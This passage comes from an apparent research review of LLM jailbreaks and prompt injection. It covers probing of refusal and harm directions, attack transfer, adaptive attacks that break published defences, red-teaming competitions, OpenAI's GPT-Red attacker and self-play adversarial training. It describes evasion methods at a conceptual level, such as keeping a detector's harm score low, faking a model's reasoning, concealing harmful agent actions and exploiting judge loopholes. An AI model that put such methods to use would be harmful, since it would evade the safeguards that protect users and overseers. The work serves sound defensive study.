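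The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, gave consistently better results. If every attack left the same simple trace, a probe trained on nine of them should have recognised the tenth.

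Neither experiment settles the matter. Ball and colleagues showed that one intervention can restore refusal after many kinds of attack. Given what Joad and colleagues found, this could mean that all jailbreak vectors partly push the model away from refusal, even if they differ in other ways. Ball and colleagues claim only that the vectors share a component. They also left out attacks that use Base64 or ROT13 encoding and attacks that take several turns, which seem among the most likely to work differently.

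The probes may fail on a new attack even if success depends on a feature that the attacks share. Ball and colleagues found that activations cluster by type of jailbreak, so the activations for a new type could all fall on one side of a probe's cut-off. The probe's accuracy would then be poor, even if it ranked those prompts correctly. Some tests were also small. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 prompts. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

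The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the attacks Ball and colleagues analysed succeeded on more than half the requests. In the other study, the median success rate was 10% or less on four models and 26% on the Mistral model, where the probes transferred best. A common mechanism may be easier to find in weakly protected models, but neither team tested this.

### Recognising harm without refusing

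Work from 2025 and 2026 separates representing a request as harmful from refusing it, two steps that the earlier studies often treated as one. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a direction for harmfulness appears at the end of the user's request and a separate direction for refusal appears just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

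*HARC* (2026) examined the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same structure across five model families. The directions separate in certain layers, mainly the late ones in Llama. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks use this separation to suppress refusal, whether or not the harm signal is present.

The harm signal can also persist while the model gives a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn into the middle of its answer. The activations at those tokens distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. So the model continues the harmful answer even though it has information that it could use to stop.

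An attack can interfere with the model's recognition of harm or with the refusal that should follow. Presumably, an unfamiliar format weakens recognition, and a conflict between objectives weakens refusal. A few results from Ball and colleagues fit this division. Prompts that hid the request among unrelated tasks reduced the harm signal most, while one role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B but reduced the signal only a little. Overall, how much an attack reduced the signal did not predict how often it succeeded.

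These measurements are hard to interpret because Ball and colleagues measured the harm signal at a token that Arditi and colleagues link to the decision to refuse. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the request instead, the reductions were smaller on most models.

### Why attacks transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer among 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. They measured a prompt's strength on the source model by the average harmfulness of that model's ten replies. They counted the prompt as successful on the target model if the most harmful of the target's ten replies passed a threshold.

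They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If the lists share 60 of their 100 entries, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

Prompts that were strong on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target, and strength predicted success better when the models were similar. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

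This analysis measures how well prompts' strength on one model ranks them by their success on another, not how many prompts transfer. The ranking would be excellent even if only 1% of the prompts worked on a well-defended target, provided those were the strongest on the first model.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether making models more similar improved transfer. They trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests and mixed in the source model's own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per 100 to about 59. Transfer improved in all three pairs they tried.

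For the fixed set of prompts, this means only that the source model had become better at identifying the ones that work on the target, because the target had not changed. New GCG suffixes provide stronger evidence, since those found on the imitating model succeeded against the target more often than those found on the original source model. The imitation used none of the target's answers to harmful requests, so the target's ordinary answers must reveal something about its weaknesses.

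Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. Their experiment suggests that representations matter, but it does not rule out the training gaps. Similar models can probably read many of the same encodings and follow the same kinds of instruction, so attacks that depend on those abilities would also transfer between them.

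*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a model's activations can be used to predict whether a jailbreak will transfer to a version that someone else has trained further. For versions of Llama-2-7B's chat model, predictions based on the 15th layer or later were right at least about 75% of the time, even for a version left out of the predictor's training. This does not conflict with the result from Kirch and colleagues, who tested on a new kind of attack rather than a new model.

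An attack fails to transfer when the target model lacks something the attack needs. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the Base64 requests that worked on GPT-4, and Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse the role play that worked on both GPT models. An attack can also fit the model it was developed on too closely to work on others, as happened with GCG suffixes after a long search and with the collapsed attacker that Lee and colleagues trained.

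### One weakness or several?

Wei and colleagues found that role play did better than Base64 on GPT-4 but worse on Claude v1.3, and Fang and colleagues found similar reversals among their 30 attacks. These results contradict the simplest version of the idea of one shared weakness, in which each attack has a strength, each model has a threshold, and an attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the threshold. If that were true, a stronger attack would do at least as well as a weaker one on every model.

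Several weaknesses therefore explain a model's uneven scores better than a single weakness does. A model may fail to recognise a request as harmful, recognise the harm but not refuse, or fail to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Its developers may have trained it against one of these failures and not the others. The evidence for a common mechanism fits this explanation if attacks interfere at different points but all end by suppressing refusal. That shared last step would explain why one intervention can block many attacks, but it would not make a model equally vulnerable to all of them.

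An experiment that could decide the question would use one model and about ten attack families that differ in carrier:

1. Put harmless requests in the same packaging as the harmful ones, and keep only the families whose prompts the model can follow.
2. During successful attacks, restore the refusal signal to its level for the plain request and leave everything else unchanged. In a separate run, restore only the harm signal.
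3. Make ten copies of the model and train each one to resist a different family, with the same number of examples.
4. Test every copy against all ten families, and on the harmless requests from step 1.

Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything in a certain format would look robust, as Claude v1.3 did with role play. If the attacks all exploit one weakness, training against any family should protect about as well against the other nine. If they exploit several, each copy of the model should improve mainly against the family it was trained against and similar ones. In that case, restoring the harm signal should block some families but not others, even if restoring the refusal signal blocks them all.

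## How do defences fare against attackers who adapt to them?

A developer can add a defence to a model, such as a filter or further training, and report how many known attacks it stops. But a real attacker who is blocked will try something else. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has changed in response to the target or defence. Research on image recognition showed how much such adaptation matters before chatbots were in wide use.

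### Image defences that only hid the gradient

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, and attackers can make it choose the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To find these changes, they usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Each was claimed to hold even against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the classifier's weaknesses in place.

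The researchers found three versions of this and a way round each:

- Some defences first cleaned the picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Because this step changes the picture only a little, the attacker can run it as usual but ignore it when calculating the gradient.
- Some added randomness, which made any single gradient unreliable. The attacker can average over many random draws.
- Some put the picture through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, whose gradient behaves normally.

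Of the seven defences that hid the gradient, the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. With four of these defences, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The other two defences trained the classifier on attacked pictures and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that an attack without the model's weights does better than an attack that uses them. Extra access can only help an attacker, so the attack with the weights must be badly designed, and its failure is no evidence for the defence. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit. Other researchers began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs do not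 cover every way of hiding a gradient.

### Four different attacks on every picture

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, follow the gradient but use different loss functions. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square makes random changes and uses only the classifier's scores.

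AutoAttack was run on 49 models from published papers, without being adjusted to any of them. For 48 of them, robustness (the share of pictures a model still labels correctly under attack) was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table gives the robustness of three models under each attack.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
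|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% | 31.4% |
| B | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| C | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |

On model A, APGD-CE barely worked, while two other attacks succeeded on every picture. APGD-CE is prone to fail when a classifier is extremely confident, because its gradient shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. When p is almost 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. APGD-DLR avoids this by using a measure of progress that does not depend on confidence.

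Model C, on which all the attacks gave similar results, is more typical. On 46 of the models, running all four attacks lowered measured robustness by at most 2.2 points more than the best single attack did. Using several attacks mainly protected the tester against choosing the wrong one. The largest gap between each attack and the best attack on the same model was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square, 59 for FAB and 12 for APGD-DLR.

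*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences, for which AutoAttack became the standard test. The leaderboard also lists the best known robustness estimate from any test, so it allows for attacks that AutoAttack misses. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

### Why text is harder to attack automatically

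AutoAttack did well against image classifiers without adapting to any defence. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), there is no equivalent attack for language models. For images, the gradient predicts well how a tiny change to a pixel will affect the output. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and even small changes in wording can alter a model's response unpredictably.

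Image attacks also have an exact definition. The change to the image must stay within a set size and the model must mislabel the result, so the tester needs no judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. A jailbreak prompt can take any form, and a judge has to decide whether the response is harmful.

Simple programs attack image classifiers far better than people can, but Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that human experts still routinely outperformed programs against language models. Developers had no efficient and reliable attack, so they tested their defences on fixed lists of old prompts or ran a general algorithm such as GCG on a small compute budget. The researchers consider this testing worse than what was done in image recognition a decade earlier.

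### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

To show the effect, they attacked 12 published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences change the model itself. They are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
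- Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious text. They are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel sees whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key, and MELON runs the model a second time with a different task to see whether it takes the same actions.

Ten of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search led by a language model, and people in a competition. For each defence, they chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. They tested eight defences against both the search and the people, all on AgentDojo, a test in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and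 reads text that an attacker has planted. They tested the other four against the trained model, which they gave the methods section of the paper describing the defence. They used the gradient method only against RPO, because they consider such methods unreliable for text.

The trained attacker succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient method. Against Data Sentinel, the trained attacker redirected the model to a different task, which the model then got right more than 80% of the time, about as often as with no defence. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate (ASR) was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%.

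The next table covers the seven defences that can be added to any model. ASR is the share of 80 test cases in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack used one template, while the search could send up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
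| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in three cases out of four. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have reported that the model was perfectly robust.

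PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with no attacker present, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

GPT-5 Mini is a further exception. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered the attack success rate on it from 75% to 47%, while prompting defences had little effect on the other models tested. The researchers still conclude that such defences make a model no more robust. They expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test that. Each case had only one run of the search, and results vary a lot from run to run.

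One experiment tested how much information about a defence helps a search for attacks. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full details. Most of its success therefore came from repeated attempts with feedback from the defended system.

The 12 defences do not include designs in which the assistant plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The team left these out because attacks on most of the chosen test cases would be certain to fail against them. These designs suit fewer tasks, since an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Within their limits, though, their protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

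### Does it matter that the attacker has so much computation?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, as security researchers normally do, rather than how much effort it takes to break. A filter may still be worth having if most of the attackers a company meets only copy known prompts, and the researchers agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Cryptography also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking it would take more than current technology can supply, so it gives far stronger protection than a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

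The objection is sound for estimates of everyday harm. If a company expects attackers only to copy existing prompts, an ASR of 96% is little help in estimating its losses. But an attacker who finds a working prompt can share it, so the people who copy prompts may soon have one that gets past the filter.

The search also needed less effort than the objection suggests. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, which is few enough for one person to send by hand. Its access was less realistic, because when attacking the filters it received the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. Testers can measure effort directly, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does by estimating what it costs to break each model.

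### Defences that faced adaptive attacks in 2026

Some newer defences have gone through adaptive tests, with mixed results. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined JBShield, a defence that calculates two scores from the target's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high. JBShield's developers had tested it against a version of GCG adapted to the defence and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B.

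Derya and Sunar adapted GCG differently and succeeded 46% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53% in the best one. Their version kept the harm score low, which was enough because JBShield needs both scores to be high to flag a prompt. The original 0% shows that an adaptive test can also be too narrow, since it covers one way of adapting and another may work.

They then proposed their own defence, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction, the pattern that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusing, at several layers and token positions. This gives 15 numbers, and RTV calculates how unusual they are:

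d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of 15 numbers for the new prompt, μ is the average list for ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. A prompt can get a high d even if each number is normal by itself, as long as the combination is rare.

When the attacker knew exactly how RTV worked, the researchers' best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. They think suppressing the refusal signal conflicts with keeping the 15 numbers normal, and the attacker has to do both. The result is promising but narrow. The same team designed the defence and the attacks, and all the attacks were of the GCG type, so the 7% is no evidence about attacks that use stories or role play.

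OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition. When they replayed the attacks that people had written for that competition, none worked. An attacker that could query the model therefore found weaknesses that the stored attacks missed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this was a weaker test than one with an unfamiliar attacker.

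### People against a search algorithm

The 2025 study ran both the search and the competition on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one competitor succeeded in each.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt they could see the assistant's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Usually fewer than 500 people tried a given scenario, and each could try as often as they liked. The search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario.

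The 100% therefore counts every scenario in which at least one person succeeded, so it can be high even if each person would be a poor attacker alone. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Nasr and colleagues add that several independent runs would probably have improved the search's result, and that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

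Pooling is still the right way to count if a product will face a crowd, but it doesn't compare one person with one program. The crowd also used queries more efficiently than the search did.

The competition's success rates per attempt do not reliably measure how well the defences work. Participants faced the same scenario with and without Spotlighting, and on four of six models a larger share of attempts succeeded when Spotlighting was used. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 29% without it and 44% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but participants may also have reused attacks that had worked without the defence, or the more skilled participants may have spent more time on the defended version.

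The search covered many formats, languages and encodings, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. This is a reason to keep human testers even when a program matches their success rate, because the two may find different attacks.

### People against GPT-Red

By July 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that seemed much better than human attackers. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The attacker had to get an AI agent to take a harmful action, and usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing it.

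The two sides worked under different conditions.

| | People | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The whole conversation so far and the exact action to cause | Usually the latest user message and the text to be replaced |
| Feedback | The agent's response to each attempt | The agent's response, judges' scores and often token probabilities |
| Attempts | Repeated attempts; 464 people made about 272,000 on 13 models | A limited number of queries, then one final attack |

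People saw more of the conversation, while GPT-Red got more detailed feedback. People also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with the other models, because the competition included it only in the last wave. On several models, attacks succeeded more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and begun to reuse it. GPT-5.1 was the only model that did not receive that many attempts.

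Feedback from the target helps attackers a great deal. Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, write a single attack for each scenario. Without access to the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red, which had learned to use such queries, did better still.

The 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human attack, since Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report that people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), the lowest such share of any model. The share for GPT-5.1 must have been at least as high, unless OpenAI's copy used different scenarios or scoring. GPT-Red's 84% may well be higher than the combined human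 share, but showing that would require pooling people's successes, as the 2025 study did.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every way, and that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. The competition could not test this fully because the organisers had fixed the harmful action and the place where the attacker could insert text, whereas a person attacking a real product can choose both.

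The evidence on whether automated attackers find new classes of attack is mixed. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering attacks that imitate the target model's own reasoning. But participants in the 2025 competition had used fake reasoning about 13,900 times, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red and the participants seem to have found much the same idea separately.

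GPT-Red has also succeeded outside a benchmark, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Its attacks can therefore carry over from a simulation to a working system, but one system and three goals are too few to estimate a success rate.

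### What public competitions add

Competitions bring in people with different ideas, and their results show how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. In the 2025 competition, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

These figures are for models without their usual filters, which the organisers asked companies to switch off. Participants also knew more than a real attacker normally would. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the results leave out attacks that build up over a conversation.

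Attacks written by many people can be less varied than the number of people suggests. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that differed by only a few words. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. A few skilled people strongly influenced the results, as a few strong attacks did in the comparisons of automated methods.

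The competition's researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Only 44 attacks came from Opus, but the difference is large. A large collection of attacks that broke weak models can therefore still be a poor test of a strong one.

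Gray Swan, the security company that ran this competition, opened a larger one on October 20, 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new contest offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until November 2. The models on the public site have their guardrails on. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent and bar anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

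Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first competition, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. A model that survives a competition today may be more robust than its predecessors, but it may also have faced fewer capable attackers.

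The attacks remain in use after a competition ends. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks from 19 competitions. It reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026.

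## Does training on generated attacks protect against unfamiliar ones?

A developer can use the attacks that a generator finds to train the model that failed against them, which is called adversarial training. In its usual mathematical form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

average over requests x of [max over a in A of L(θ, a(x))]

Here A is the set of attacks that an attacker may use, a(x) is request x as modified by attack a, and L is a loss that is high when the model does what the attacker wants. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst attack on each request. Nobody can calculate it for text, because A is too large, so developers train on attacks that people or programs have already found.

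If a model is trained on attacks from a fixed list, it can lower its loss by learning what the prompts have in common, such as a stock phrase or a layout. It may then do well on the list and still fail against a new attack. Wallace and colleagues cite this overfitting as a reason for building GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker. Overfitting would also explain why MetaSecAlign, a trained defence, stopped almost all of a fixed set of attacks but few of those that adapted to it.

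OpenAI's own tests show that a fixed list of attacks may reveal little about a model's robustness. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's safety tests, includes results for known prompt injections hidden in connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 withstood 64.9% of these attacks and GPT-5.2 withstood 97.1%. GPT-5.5 withstood 100%, but GPT-Red still reliably broke it.

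One remedy is to train on a longer and more varied list of attacks. WildTeaming, the 2024 method that combines requests and tactics at random, took thousands of jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots and used them to write training examples. Its training data also included harmless requests in the same styles, so a model could not do well by refusing everything that looked like a jailbreak. A model trained on this data sees far more tactics than one trained on a few published attacks. But the list includes only tactics that users had already tried, and it does not change as the model learns to resist them.

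### Training both sides at once

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn together, so the attacks change as the defence improves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents a version called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. The model rewrites a plain request as an adversarial prompt, then answers that prompt as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. A separate model judges the result, and reinforcement learning updates the shared weights.

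The study argues that this kind of training would end in a safe model if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Let r be the judge's score for the defender, between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise r and the attacker tries to lower it. The study assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. The argument then has two steps:

1. The defender's average score at equilibrium, v, is at least 0. If it were lower, the defender could do better by refusing everything.
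2. No prompt gives the defender an average score below v. If one did, the attacker would switch to it.

Every possible prompt therefore gets an average score of at least 0, which the study counts as safe.

The second step needs an attacker that can find any prompt that works, but a real attacker model finds only some of them. If it never writes encoded requests, the defender isn't trained to refuse them, and training can converge with that weakness still in place. The guarantee then fails for unfamiliar attacks, where a developer needs it most. According to the study, training may not reach a perfect equilibrium in practice. In the guarantee, "safe" also means only that the judge scored the reply as safe, so the defender may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

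Even a true equilibrium would guarantee only a prompt's average score. Suppose nine out of ten replies to a prompt are useful and score 0.5, and the tenth is harmful and scores −1. The average is 0.35, which satisfies the guarantee, but someone who sends the prompt repeatedly will soon get the harmful reply. At equilibrium this can happen only with prompts the attacker doesn't use, because the defender would gain by dropping the harmful reply to any prompt the attacker does use.

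The rewards in training also differ from those in the proof. The defender gains or loses points based on whether its reply is harmless, and separately on whether it refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. A classifier decides whether each prompt is harmful. The attacker gets the defender's total with the opposite sign. If each part is worth one point, the defender's total is as follows:

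| Prompt, according to the classifier | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 |

The last row describes a request disguised so well that the classifier labels it harmless. The defender's penalty for a harmful answer is then no larger than its penalty for an unnecessary refusal. The attacker also loses points if the classifier labels its rewrite differently from the original request. This rule keeps harmful and harmless prompts balanced in training, but it steers the attacker away from the disguises that are hardest to detect.

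Self-RedTeam still improved on training one side at a time. Its attacks were 21.8% more diverse, as measured with embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Its defender was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a test built with WildTeaming's tactics, than one trained against a fixed attacker. Letting the model reason privately before each move made its attacks more varied and reduced unnecessary refusals. The WildJailbreak result is useful evidence about unfamiliar attacks because the tactics came from people rather than from Self-RedTeam's own attacker. But the test is static, so it does not show how the model would fare against someone who adapted to it.

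### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale. GPT-Red started with the weights of GPT-5.5, and training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. The training repeats these steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a set of files and one of several defender models.
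2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. It can also write code that tests many variants at once. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid and gives it a reward of zero if it is not.
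5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The reward for completing the task matters because a defender that refused to do anything would otherwise look perfectly robust.

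The validity checks stop GPT-Red from using powers that a real attacker would not have. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but not the search tool that fetches it. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool response or a few unprotected files, and in some tasks it must also keep to a set format or length. Programs and language models check that its attacks follow these rules.

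The attackers also exploited gaps in the scoring. One task prohibited the defender from using pictographic symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models often used ambiguous cases like this one. Such an attack exposes a badly written rule, so training on it teaches a model little about resisting manipulation.

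GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, though less than on prompt injections. A rubric scores each jailbreak by how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or some other superficial change. Another rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation. The second filter probably excludes gibberish suffixes like GCG's, so training on GPT-Red's jailbreaks is unlikely to prepare a model for them.

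During training, GPT-Red moved from blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions to elaborate text that imitates the defender's reasoning. In smaller experiments with direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the application developer's instructions, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist one approach and rose again when the attacker found another. The researchers also trained defenders against a prompted attacker that did not learn, in one version that could test its attacks first and another that could not. On withheld tests, the defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

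### One defender or nine

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Self-RedTeam's gain in diversity is consistent with this, because it was measured relative to an attacker that faced an unchanging defender. A single learning defender may lead to more diverse attacks than an unchanging one, but still not be enough to prevent this collapse.

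Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders helped, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack. To see why, suppose there are three strategies and three defenders, and each defender is vulnerable to a different strategy and resists the other two. An attacker that always uses the same strategy succeeds a third of the time, and so does one that picks at random. An attacker that first tests the defender to find its weakness can succeed every time, but only if it can still use all three strategies. With a single defender, it could succeed every time even if it could use only the one strategy that works.

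To see whether this happened in practice, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders that did not learn. They then tried the attacks it found on each defender against the other eight. Many failed, which they take as evidence that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

On its own, a failure to transfer is weak evidence of variety. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker that collapsed into near-identical prompts, and those also failed on most other models. Stronger evidence is that one attacker found working attacks for several defenders and those attacks often failed against others, so it must have written something different for each. The differences could still be in wording and detail, with the same basic tactic throughout. An attacker could also learn exactly one tactic per defender and use it every time. The researchers report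 that GPT-Red's attacks varied a great deal even within a single task, but they base this on reading examples and give no diversity score.

The broad training seems to have made GPT-Red better at unfamiliar work. In one exercise, it attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

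### GPT-5.6 against five sets of attacks

OpenAI finished GPT-Red's self-play training before using GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in that self-play, and its attacker had stopped learning, so the equilibrium argument would not apply to it even in theory.

The results depend heavily on how OpenAI chose the attacks.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Attacks withstood |
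|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, while querying the model | The test tasks | 99.95% |
| Copy of a public competition | GPT-Red, while querying the model | The scenarios | 96.2% |
| Fake reasoning | A trained attacker that specialised in it | The stored attacks | 95.9% |
| Withheld hard attacks and domains | Automated attackers, in advance | The attacks, the tasks or the whole domain | Just over 50% to 89% |
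| Competition attacks | People, in advance | The attackers and the scenarios | 100% |

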